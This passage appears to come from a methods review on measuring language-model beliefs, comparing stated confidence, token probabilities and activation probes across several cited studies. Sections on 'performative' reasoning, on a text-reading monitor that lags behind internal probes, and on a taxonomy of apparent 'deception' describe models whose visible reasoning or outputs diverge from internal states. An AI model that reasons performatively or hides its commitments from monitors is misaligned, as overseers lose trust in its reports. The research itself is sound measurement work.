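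GPT-4 also answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so it could see its earlier answers. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that consistency in such a conversation may come from the pressure to continue a text coherently. One chance answer can make later answers agree with it, creating correlations that look like a common trait. For a test with paraphrases, it is better to put each one in a fresh conversation.

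Even answers from fresh conversations are not independent respondents, because they share the same weights and training. They may be independent draws from the model's distribution of answers, as Lin acknowledges, and a thousand of them give a precise estimate of what this model does with this prompt. But they carry no more information about other prompts or propositions than one precise reading would. In the companion article on workflow, Lin separates the unit of observation, a single answer, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. Counting units of observation as experimental units is called pseudoreplication.

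Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much correlation between answers to the same question inflates the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is that correlation. With 50 propositions, 20 answers to each and ρ = 0.80, the design effect is 1 + 0.80 × 19 = 16.2. The 1,000 answers then carry as much information as about 62 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the correlation is too small by a factor of about four. Averaging the 20 answers for each proposition and computing the standard error from the 50 averages corrects this.

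The propositions can be clustered too. Twenty questions about the right temperature for a cake concern one implanted fact, and a model that has absorbed the fact will probably change its answer to most of them. If a study makes a claim about implanted facts in general, its sample size is the number of facts.

Using many models as respondents is of limited help. *GYROval* reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave a Lithuanian questionnaire on organisational psychology to 37 models and found that their answers varied little and were similar across models. Even without these problems, a panel of other models would be the wrong sample for testing whether one model has changed its mind. Propositions are the natural cases for that test, provided that researchers say what kind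 they sampled, because the loadings and intercepts may differ for another kind.

### Scalar invariance and single propositions

If a channel passes every test up to the scalar level, researchers can compare the average belief in 200 propositions before and after an event. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee they can compare the scores of individual propositions. Scalar invariance guarantees that equal beliefs have equal expected scores, but comparing individual scores requires the reverse, that equal scores imply equal expected beliefs.

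The two differ because of regression to the mean. The best estimate of the latent value lies between the score and the average of the group it comes from. The noisier the measure, the closer the estimate is to that average. If the groups have different averages or different reliabilities, the same score leads to different estimates. With "before" as the reference group, Sočan's formula for the difference is

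κ(1 − ω after) + (ω after − ω before) × C

Here κ is the change in the average latent value, and ω (omega) is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the latent variable. C is the observed score, converted to the latent scale and expressed as a distance from the earlier average. Suppose an event raises the average belief by half a standard deviation and ω falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If one proposition is read before the event and another after it, and both score one standard deviation below the earlier average, their expected beliefs differ by 0.5 × 0.30 + (−0.10) × (−1) = 0.25 standard deviations, even though their scores are equal.

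In practice the error is often small. Sočan reanalysed a resilience questionnaire that had passed the scalar test for people with more and less education. The more educated group's average was 0.34 standard deviations higher, and its ω was slightly lower (0.79 against 0.84). For people with the same score, estimated resilience differed between the groups by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or less out of 40. The error disappears as ω approaches 1, which is a good reason to average several paraphrases before interpreting the score of a single proposition.

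Strict invariance doesn't remove the problem, because the formula includes κ, the average belief, even when the noise stays the same. Any event that changes the average belief breaks the condition for comparing single scores, however well the channel works. Researchers may be able to show that a debate weakened a model's beliefs on average, but not which beliefs it weakened, if they have only one noisy score for each belief before the debate and one after.

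## Do a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities agree?

Researchers who lose access to a model's token probabilities often use its stated confidence instead, so a comparison can easily end up with token probabilities on one side and stated confidence on the other. How well the two agree depends partly on which token probability the researcher means, because "logprobs" can refer to at least three quantities.

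### Three readings called "logprobs"

Suppose a model is asked for the standard oven temperature for a cake and answers "350°F". The answer probability is the probability of those tokens given the question. To get the truth probability, usually written P(True), the researcher shows the model the answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". To get the expected rating, the researcher asks the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 and averages the possible numbers, weighting each by its probability. The scores below are invented.

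| Reading | Question to the model | What the researcher scores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | What is the standard oven temperature for a cake? | The tokens "350°F" | 0.55 |
| Truth probability | Is the answer "350°F" true or false? | The token "True" | 0.96 |
| Expected rating | How confident are you in "350°F", from 0 to 100? | The weighted average of the numbers | 0.91 |

A model with hardly any doubt could produce all three. Its answer probability is low because the probability is split between the wording it gave and others it might have written, such as "350 degrees" or "About 350°F". The answer probability and the truth probability are nearly the same for a yes-or-no question about a proposition, because the answer is a judgment of whether the proposition is true, but they can differ greatly for open questions.

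The expected rating, which Martorell and Bianchi also use, is a self-report scored without sampling, so it agrees well with the written number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports a rank correlation between the two that averaged 0.89 over four datasets for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of how models rate general statements about kinds of things, reports correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. These correlations show how much information a model loses by settling on one number, but they provide little evidence about whether its self-report agrees with its answer probability or its truth probability.

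Even this close agreement depends on how the expected rating is calculated. The formula in *Evaluation Pitfalls* averages the tens digit and the units digit separately, because commercial services return probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit the model wrote. If a model is equally likely to write 90 or 85, its expected rating should be 87.5. But when the model writes 90, the formula combines an average tens digit of 8.5 with a units digit of 0 and gives 85, and when it writes 85, the units digit is 5 and the formula gives 90.

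### Sentence probabilities and judgments about sentences

The first comparisons between a model's probabilities and its prompted answers were about grammar. To test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as prompting. The results of the two methods also correlated less as the task and the prompt became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a prompted question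 is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Part of this result does not hold for larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters on pairs of good and bad sentences. Direct readings were more accurate than prompted judgments in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in larger ones, including those with 70 billion. The two methods also often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.25. If two methods are each right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 raises that to 86.5%.

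Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's prompted judgments predict its own sentence probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. A prompted judgment seems to draw on knowledge that similar models share rather than on the model's own probabilities.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a case where probabilities do much worse than asking the model directly. The task was to place emphasis correctly. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The small models did better when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences,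 but the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose between the sentences.

Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising a word unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable regardless of which is better. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and boldface with random symbols, which made the sentences even less typical. Accuracy based on sentence probabilities then fell proportionally more than accuracy on the forced choice. Readings of belief have the same weakness, because an answer's probability depends on both what the model takes to be true and how it tends to write. The probability can therefore rise after a conversation that changed only the model's style.

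### When the first token is not the answer

For multiple-choice questions, researchers often look only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply and take the most probable option letter as the model's choice. This fails if the model would have begun with "Sure" or declined to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token choice with the written answer in six chat models. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two differed in 66% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 13% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they differed in 9% to 51% of cases.

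Refusals explained part of the mismatch between first-token and written answers, and formatting also mattered. When the instructions contained a sample question with the line "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, against 32% under another instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that shuffling the options changed written answers less than first-token answers, at least in models whose first token often disagreed with the text.

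Those models are old, but newer ones fail in the same way when the scoring rule doesn't fit the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five open models to reason before answering science questions and then scored the first character of the reply. Accuracy fell from 71–90% under other prompts to 10–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. Song and colleagues avoided the problem by ending their prompts with "My answer is" and reading the probabilities after those words.

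A first-token reading also depends on how the probability is calculated, even when the prompt stays the same. Some researchers use the raw probability of the chosen letter, and others divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. If a model puts 0.08 on "A", 0.02 on the other letters and the rest on words that could begin a reply, the raw reading is 0.08 and the rescaled one is 0.80. A researcher who switched from one calculation to the other between readings would record a large change in belief, even though the model had not changed. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two calculations using expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066.

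### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured stated confidence and token probability on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, their five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability. When the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the gaps were in the same direction for every model.

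On four easier tests, the ECE of the two signals differed less, and sometimes the stated confidence was better calibrated. The two signals can have the same ECE and still disagree, because one can be too high and the other too low by the same amount. The gap between them cannot be constant, since a stated confidence cannot be 25 points above a token probability of 0.80. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the worst overconfidence where accuracy was low and the model stated high confidence despite spreading its probability over many options. Stated confidence thus varies less than token probability between hard and easy questions.

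Some models did not always state a number. Under one of the five prompt variants, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the items in a test of film reviews. Under other variants, it gave one for every item in some tests. If the prompt changes along with the channel, the two sets of results may therefore cover different questions.

Other studies disagree about which signal is more informative. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Evaluation Pitfalls*, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.661, against 0.623 for the probability of the class label it chose. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that for small models, the spread of token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than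 stated confidence, which was nearly always at the top of the scale.

### The same answer in different contexts

Some of this disagreement may come from the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* used short answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations of model and set. It kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when computing the token score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

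| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it looks better than the token score after the bare question and worse after either instruction. Switching between the bare question and the original prompt changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only clear differences. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but it was mostly small when models picked a lettered option.

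The instruction to be brief accounts for most of the rise, probably because a model given only the question might begin with a full sentence. Selection also contributes, because a model picks tokens that are probable in the context where it writes, which makes its answers look more confident there than elsewhere. The researchers compared answers from the original prompt with ones the same models had given under the short instruction. The two sets scored almost equally after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answers from that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

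Stated confidence also depends on wording. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with a correct one in either of two accepted spellings, the model stated 0.114 more confidence in the standard spelling than in the alternative. The difference in confidence between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was only 0.056.

These results complicate studies of belief change within a conversation, even when both readings use token probabilities. Any argument or evidence given to the model comes before the second reading, so it changes the context. Researchers can remove the largest effect in this experiment by keeping the final question and instruction identical. They still have to test whether the added text changes the probability of a given wording apart from any change in belief, for example with an equally long conversation on an unrelated subject.

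### Where stated confidence comes from

AUROC and ECE measure how well a score predicts correct answers. They are poor tests of a belief measure because a model can firmly believe something false. It is more useful to test what the score depends on inside the model and whether it predicts the model's behavior.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced stated confidence through the network, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence by choosing a category such as "Almost certain". Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in these ratings, while the model's activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

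The researchers then added a high-confidence or low-confidence direction to the activations at that line break, which raised or lowered the rating. The same intervention at the colon just before the answer had no effect, although the activations there produce the probabilities of the answer's first token. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged.

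In this type of model, activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked. They describe this as the main route rather than the only one, because restoring the activations at one position recovered only part of the original confidence. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. If they are right, self-report and answer probability disagree partly because answer probability reflects how readily the model produces a string of tokens, while self-report reflects a later assessment of whether that string answers the question.

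*Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that reasoning models' stated confidence correlates strongly with the token probabilities of discourse words in their reasoning, when words typical of correct reasoning are weighed against words typical of incorrect reasoning. These words are part of the reasoning rather than the answer, so the finding does not show that the answer's own probability agrees with stated confidence.

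### Which reading predicts behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). They recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate run, the model's stated confidence in that choice. Later they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each measure predicted abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who discards stated confidence because it is less accurate would therefore lose information about whether the model will abstain.

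The causal evidence comes from Gemma. Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction to its activations moved the abstention rate from 28.2% to as low as 7.0% and as high as 66.5%. The effect is large, but the researchers built the direction by contrasting questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the margin was small. A direction built from that margin might simply make the abstain option less likely, whatever the model's confidence in its answer. The experiment also did not test whether stated confidence affects abstention, and the evidence that it does is a statistical association.

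### Offsets, slopes and rankings

A constant offset between two channels would be the easiest disagreement to correct, because researchers could subtract it. None of these studies found a purely constant offset. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* came closest, when it added a request for a probability to a prompt that already asked for a guess. With "Guess:" before the answer, the added request raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732 and barely changed its AUROC. But with "Answer:" instead, it barely changed the mean and lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709.

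The gap between stated confidence and token probability on MMLU-Pro cannot be used to correct scores on easier questions, even though it looks like an offset within that test. Suppose stated confidence averages 0.85 on a hard set and token probability averages 0.35, so a researcher subtracts 0.50 from every stated confidence. The researcher then measures beliefs on an easy set, first by stated confidence and later by token probability, and both average 0.95. The correction lowers the first score to 0.45, so the researcher would report a rise of 0.50 even though the beliefs had not changed.

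This gap behaves more like a difference in slope. If a study measures beliefs by self-report before an argument and by token probability after it, confidence will appear to fall sharply on hard questions and hold steady on easy ones. A reader could mistake this for evidence that the argument works best on weakly held beliefs. Recalibration changes the slope too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues divided GPT-4o's log-probabilities by 4.1 and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which brought its confidence into line with its accuracy. If a question has four options and the other three share the remaining probability equally, this turns 0.99 into 0.57 and 0.90 into 0.43, so the difference between the two beliefs grows from 0.09 to 0.14. The researchers can convert between these scales because they know the formula.

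No formula applied to the scores alone can correct a difference in ranking. The token score's AUROC is higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 combinations, so the order of the answers must differ between the two. The correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and option probability also suggest a difference in ranking. At a correlation of 0.35, the best linear conversion leaves errors with a standard deviation 94% as large as that of the scores being predicted. Noise and rounding may explain part of the low correlation. If each channel had a reliability of 0.70, the correlation between their noise-free parts would be 0.50, which is still too low to convert individual scores.

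Researchers can correct the average gap between a model's self-reported confidence and its token probabilities with a bridge sample, which takes both measures on the same questions with the model in the same state. This works because errors in both directions cancel. But they can't use it to work out what the first reading of a particular proposition would have been on the second measure's scale. A study that used one measure before a debate and the other afterwards could, with this correction, estimate whether the debate weakened the model's beliefs on average. Its list of the ten beliefs that changed most, however, would consist largely of propositions on which the two measures had disagreed from the start.

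## Do a model's reports match what probes find inside it?

Stated confidence and token probabilities both come from a model's output. A probe reads the activations that lead up to that output, so researchers can use it to check a report against something other than the model's words. But a model has new activations at every token, so researchers must choose whether to read the probe during a reply, after it, or just before the model answers a question about itself. This choice, called the readout position, can change a probe's score more than ten turns of conversation do.

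### Ratings and probes over ten turns

Martorell and Bianchi compared ratings with probes in eight open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a user with an everyday concern, such as a move to a new city. The study covers four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), not factual beliefs, so no outside fact can show whether a rating is right.

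To build each probe, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under two opposing instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's average activations under the two instructions. They then applied the probe to every reply in the conversations. To get a rating, they added a question to a copy of the conversation, such as how happy the model was "right now" from 0 to 9. They then discarded the copy, so no later turn contained the question or the rating.

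| State | Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 | Change in probe score over the reply, turn 1 to 10 | Shift in probe score at the answer to the rating question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | −2.81 SD |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | −5.27 SD |
| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | −1.10 SD |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | +2.96 SD |

The figures are averages over the eight models, and SD stands for standard deviation. Ratings rose for all four states, while probe scores fell for three of them. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the models became happier as they talked, but one who looked only at the probes would conclude that they became less happy.

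Two measures can drift apart and still agree within each turn. Martorell and Bianchi therefore removed the average drift and tested whether replies with higher probe scores came with higher ratings. Of the 32 combinations of model and state, 13 showed a significant positive association, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating. When they instead read the probe at the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question, 19 combinations showed such an association, and the probe explained an average of 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only the significant cases. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% in the first test and 8.4% in the second.

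Even 13.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which is too low to convert individual scores. The correlation was also too low for stated confidence and option probability.

### How asking changes the reading

The last column of the table concerns reactivity, which occurs when asking about a state changes it. Martorell and Bianchi note that reactivity has long been documented in people. Asking people about a behaviour can change how often they perform it, and asking them to report an emotion can change their physical response to it.

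Activations cannot depend on later text, so a question does not change the activations over the reply before it. If researchers then delete the question, the conversation continues as if nobody had asked it. But the model produces its rating after the question, from activations that the question has already influenced.

To measure this influence, Martorell and Bianchi compared probe scores after the same conversation at two tokens, one where the model begins to answer the rating question and one where it begins its next ordinary reply. The scores differed by a median of 3.1 SD. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores by the same median amount.

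The shift varied in size and direction between models. For focus, it ranged from −4.8 SD in one LLaMA model to +3.8 SD in the largest Gemma model. It also changed how the cases ranked. Probe scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the start of an ordinary reply and at the start of an answer to the rating question was only 0.12.

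It is less clear that the question changes anything like a mood. Every question in the study ended with a request to output only a number. The probe score at the start of an ordinary reply partly reflects the reply that follows, which here is a single digit, so the shift may come from the answer format. Martorell and Bianchi did not test other formats. Whatever the cause, a researcher who reads the same probe over an ordinary reply before an event and at an answer token after the event is using two different measuring instruments.

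### Why agreement is higher at the answer token

A probe at the answer token reads activations from a middle layer, which the remaining layers turn into probabilities for the digits of the model's rating. If the direction for "happy" overlaps with whatever makes a high digit likely, the probe score and the rating will rise together even if the digit has nothing to do with happiness. Similarly, a thermometer's display will agree with the voltage that drives it even if the sensor is broken.

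The results fit this explanation. Ratings were only weakly associated with the probe at the first token of the preceding reply, so reading a single token is not enough to produce the agreement. The association was also weak at the start of the answer to the question about length. The stronger agreement appeared only when the probe and the rating came from the same computation. A question about happiness might also produce a state that the rating then reports correctly. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe at this position may pick up both the state and the rating.

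They also tested whether the probe's direction affects the ratings by steering, which means adding that direction to the activations. Steering throughout the conversation and the question moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, they separately tested steering before the question and steering from the question onwards. Steering before the question pushed the probe score over the reply to between 9 and 16 times its usual standard deviation, but moved the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points. Steering from the question onwards moved the same ratings by 0.47 to 1.36 points. The exception was focus, whose rating moved by 0.81 points when they steered before the question. So in this small model, most ratings barely depended on the state the researchers wanted to measure.

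### What carries over to factual beliefs

These effects are probably a different size for factual beliefs. The affective ratings depend mostly on what happens after the question, whereas Kumaran and colleagues traced stated confidence in trivia answers to an assessment the model makes before the request for a rating. They also blocked parts of the network from passing information to the token that produces the rating. With a short prompt, blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking information from the line break after the answer changed up to 21%.

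Asking for confidence also seems to change the answer very little. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, removed the request for a confidence score from their classification prompts. Accuracy did not change, and the token probabilities barely did. But the request was in the same prompt as the task, so this comparison does not test the effect of asking about a belief later in a conversation. The study also found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt, all of which may well appear in an argument with a user, raised stated confidence and weakened its association with token probabilities.

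The problem with the answer token does apply here, because it follows from how these models compute their output. A probe for truth or confidence, read at the token where the model states its confidence, measures part of the same computation that produces the statement. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the report describes a belief the model held before the question.

### Three readings of the same reasoning

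The readout position matters even more in reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested how early in this text one can predict the model's answer. It studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both answered four-option questions. The easier ones came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

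The researchers read each chain of reasoning in three ways. A probe predicted the model's final choice from the activations up to a given point. For a forced answer, they cut the reasoning off at that point, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to that point and named the answer the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text showed no preference.

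On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On the hard questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the channels differed in their rate of improvement, where 0 means that two channels improved at the same rate:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
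|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference nearly disappears on hard questions for DeepSeek-R1, but only about halves for GPT-OSS.

One easy question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning performative. In a question about Python, by contrast, the probe at first favoured an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the version as Python 3, and its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

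A study that used the monitor early and the probe late would report that the model went from no opinion on the first question to near certainty, even though the probe had indicated B all along. This artifact is larger on easy questions, whereas the gap between stated confidence and token probability in the previous section was larger on hard ones. A correction estimated for one pair of channels therefore can't be used for another pair.

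Part of the monitor's delay comes from its instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe and the forced answer always had to pick a letter. A monitor more willing to guess would probably have identified the same commitment earlier.

The probe and the forced answer did not always agree either. When they differed early in the reasoning on easy questions, the forced answer was more often right for DeepSeek-R1, and the probe was more often right for GPT-OSS. In two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the forced answer became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model cut off mid-reasoning may answer from whatever it was working on then.

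If a model usually settles on its first preference, an early prediction of its answer can be correct even while the model is still deliberating. *Drop the Act* (2026) adds that forcing an answer shows when a correct answer can be extracted, but not whether the visible reasoning produced it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of commitment by tracking the answer's probability after each step. The probability typically jumped to a high value, often in a single step and well before the end, and then stayed there.

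Visible changes of mind, such as "Wait, let me reconsider", are informative about a whole response but are a poor guide to when a belief changed. When the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout an easy question, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden insight in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in other responses. But Boppana and colleagues found that these moments did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe. The pattern varied with the model, the test and the number of steps they allowed between the two events.

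### The 2023 taxonomy

Earlier studies compared probes with outputs at a single moment. They found probes slightly more accurate, and some researchers took this as a sign that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this interpretation in two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. Their output channel was a token-probability reading, not a self-report. They divided the mismatches into three types:

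| Type | Probe | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Uncertain | Confident and wrong |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |
| "Deception" | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |

Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because the pattern does not imply an intention to mislead. The pattern was common in only one dataset, CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims. GPT-J's outputs were right on 50.4% of these claims, about the rate expected from guessing, while the probe was right on 71.0%. The researchers thought a better prompt would probably change this result, so many of the apparent deceptions may result from a poor prompt.

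Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on labelled answers, while the models answered without any training on the task. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and trailed it by 1.7 points on the third.

Liu and colleagues cited as evidence of heterogeneity that a weighted average of the two channels was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. On science questions, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. But averaging two noisy readings of the same belief would also improve accuracy, so this does not show that the model holds two beliefs.

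The taxonomy sorts mismatches by confidence and correctness, but not by when or where researchers take a reading. Later studies have added both, along with interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe detects. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) uses the phrase "cognitive dissonance" differently, to mean conflicts between a model's stance and new evidence.

### A bad probe, an inaccurate report or two states

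A model's reports can differ from a probe's results because the probe is bad. Boppana and colleagues' probe combined activations from many tokens and predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the reasoning. A simpler linear probe that used one token at a time reached 32%, close to chance. With that probe alone, they would have concluded that the model stayed undecided until the end. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Kumaran and colleagues could read whether an answer was correct from tokens where changing the activations did not affect the model's stated confidence.

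Interventions are a better test than accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from the activations, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for one pairing of model and test and up to 55% for another. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a probe to predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

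Martorell and Bianchi's probes also passed such tests. When the researchers used them to steer a model in opposite directions, a judge picked the reply with more of the intended state in 63% to 97% of pairs. Poor probes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement with the ratings, although the meaning of a probe's direction may change in a long conversation. A more serious objection is that the probes may measure a reply's tone rather than the state that a rating is supposed to describe. A reply about insurance forms, for example, can sound flat whatever that state is.

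There is also good evidence that the ratings are inaccurate. Of the four probes, the one for the rated state had the strongest association with the rating in only 9 of 32 combinations. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A model's rating of its own state was also associated nearly as strongly with its rating of the user's state as with its rating of "the assistant". A general tendency to give high or low numbers would explain much of this.

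The third possibility is that both channels work but read different states. The steering experiment in LLaMA 3.2 3B supports this most directly. If the rating were a noisy report of the model's state during the reply, steering that state so strongly should have changed the rating. The previous section's distinction between an answer's probability and the model's later assessment of it is a similar case. The results on easy questions in *Reasoning Theater* can be explained without a second state, because the text could have omitted a preference that the model already had.

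In a mixed-channel comparison, a bridge sample can correct the average error of an inaccurate report if the error stays the same after the event. If the channels instead read two different states, a formula fitted before the event may fail afterwards because the states can change separately. Within turns, LLaMA 3.1 8B gave slightly higher wellbeing ratings when the probe score was higher. A formula based on this association would predict a slightly lower rating from the probe's fall of 0.86 SD over ten turns, but the rating rose by 1.44 points.

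## Does a probe keep its meaning when the context or the weights change?

A study that uses the same probe before and after an event doesn't have to convert between channels, but it still needs invariance across occasions. The probe's parameters stay fixed, but a conversation changes the activations it reads, and further training changes the weights that produce them.

### How a truth probe turns activations into a score

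To fit a truth probe, researchers run statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The simplest probe, which Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used, is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best separate the two sets. The score for a new statement is then

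score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A score above zero counts as "true".

A probe has thousands of weights, so it might separate two sets of statements without relying on anything the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by fitting four kinds of probe to Llama 3.1 8B and to a copy with random weights. On new statements about animals, every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 in the random copy, so the probes depend on something the model has learned.

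To see where a probe's offset and slope come from, suppose that a statement's activations are m + θv. All statements in the same context share m, and v is the direction in which the activations move as the latent belief θ rises. Then

score = (w · m + b) + (w · v) × θ

The first bracket is the channel offset and the second is the channel slope. Anything that moves m along w, such as a chat template or a long preceding text, changes the offset. The slope falls if v gets shorter or turns away from w. If v and w start out aligned, turning v by 30° reduces the slope to 87% of its original value (the cosine of 30°), and turning it by more than 90° makes the slope negative, so false statements score higher than true ones.

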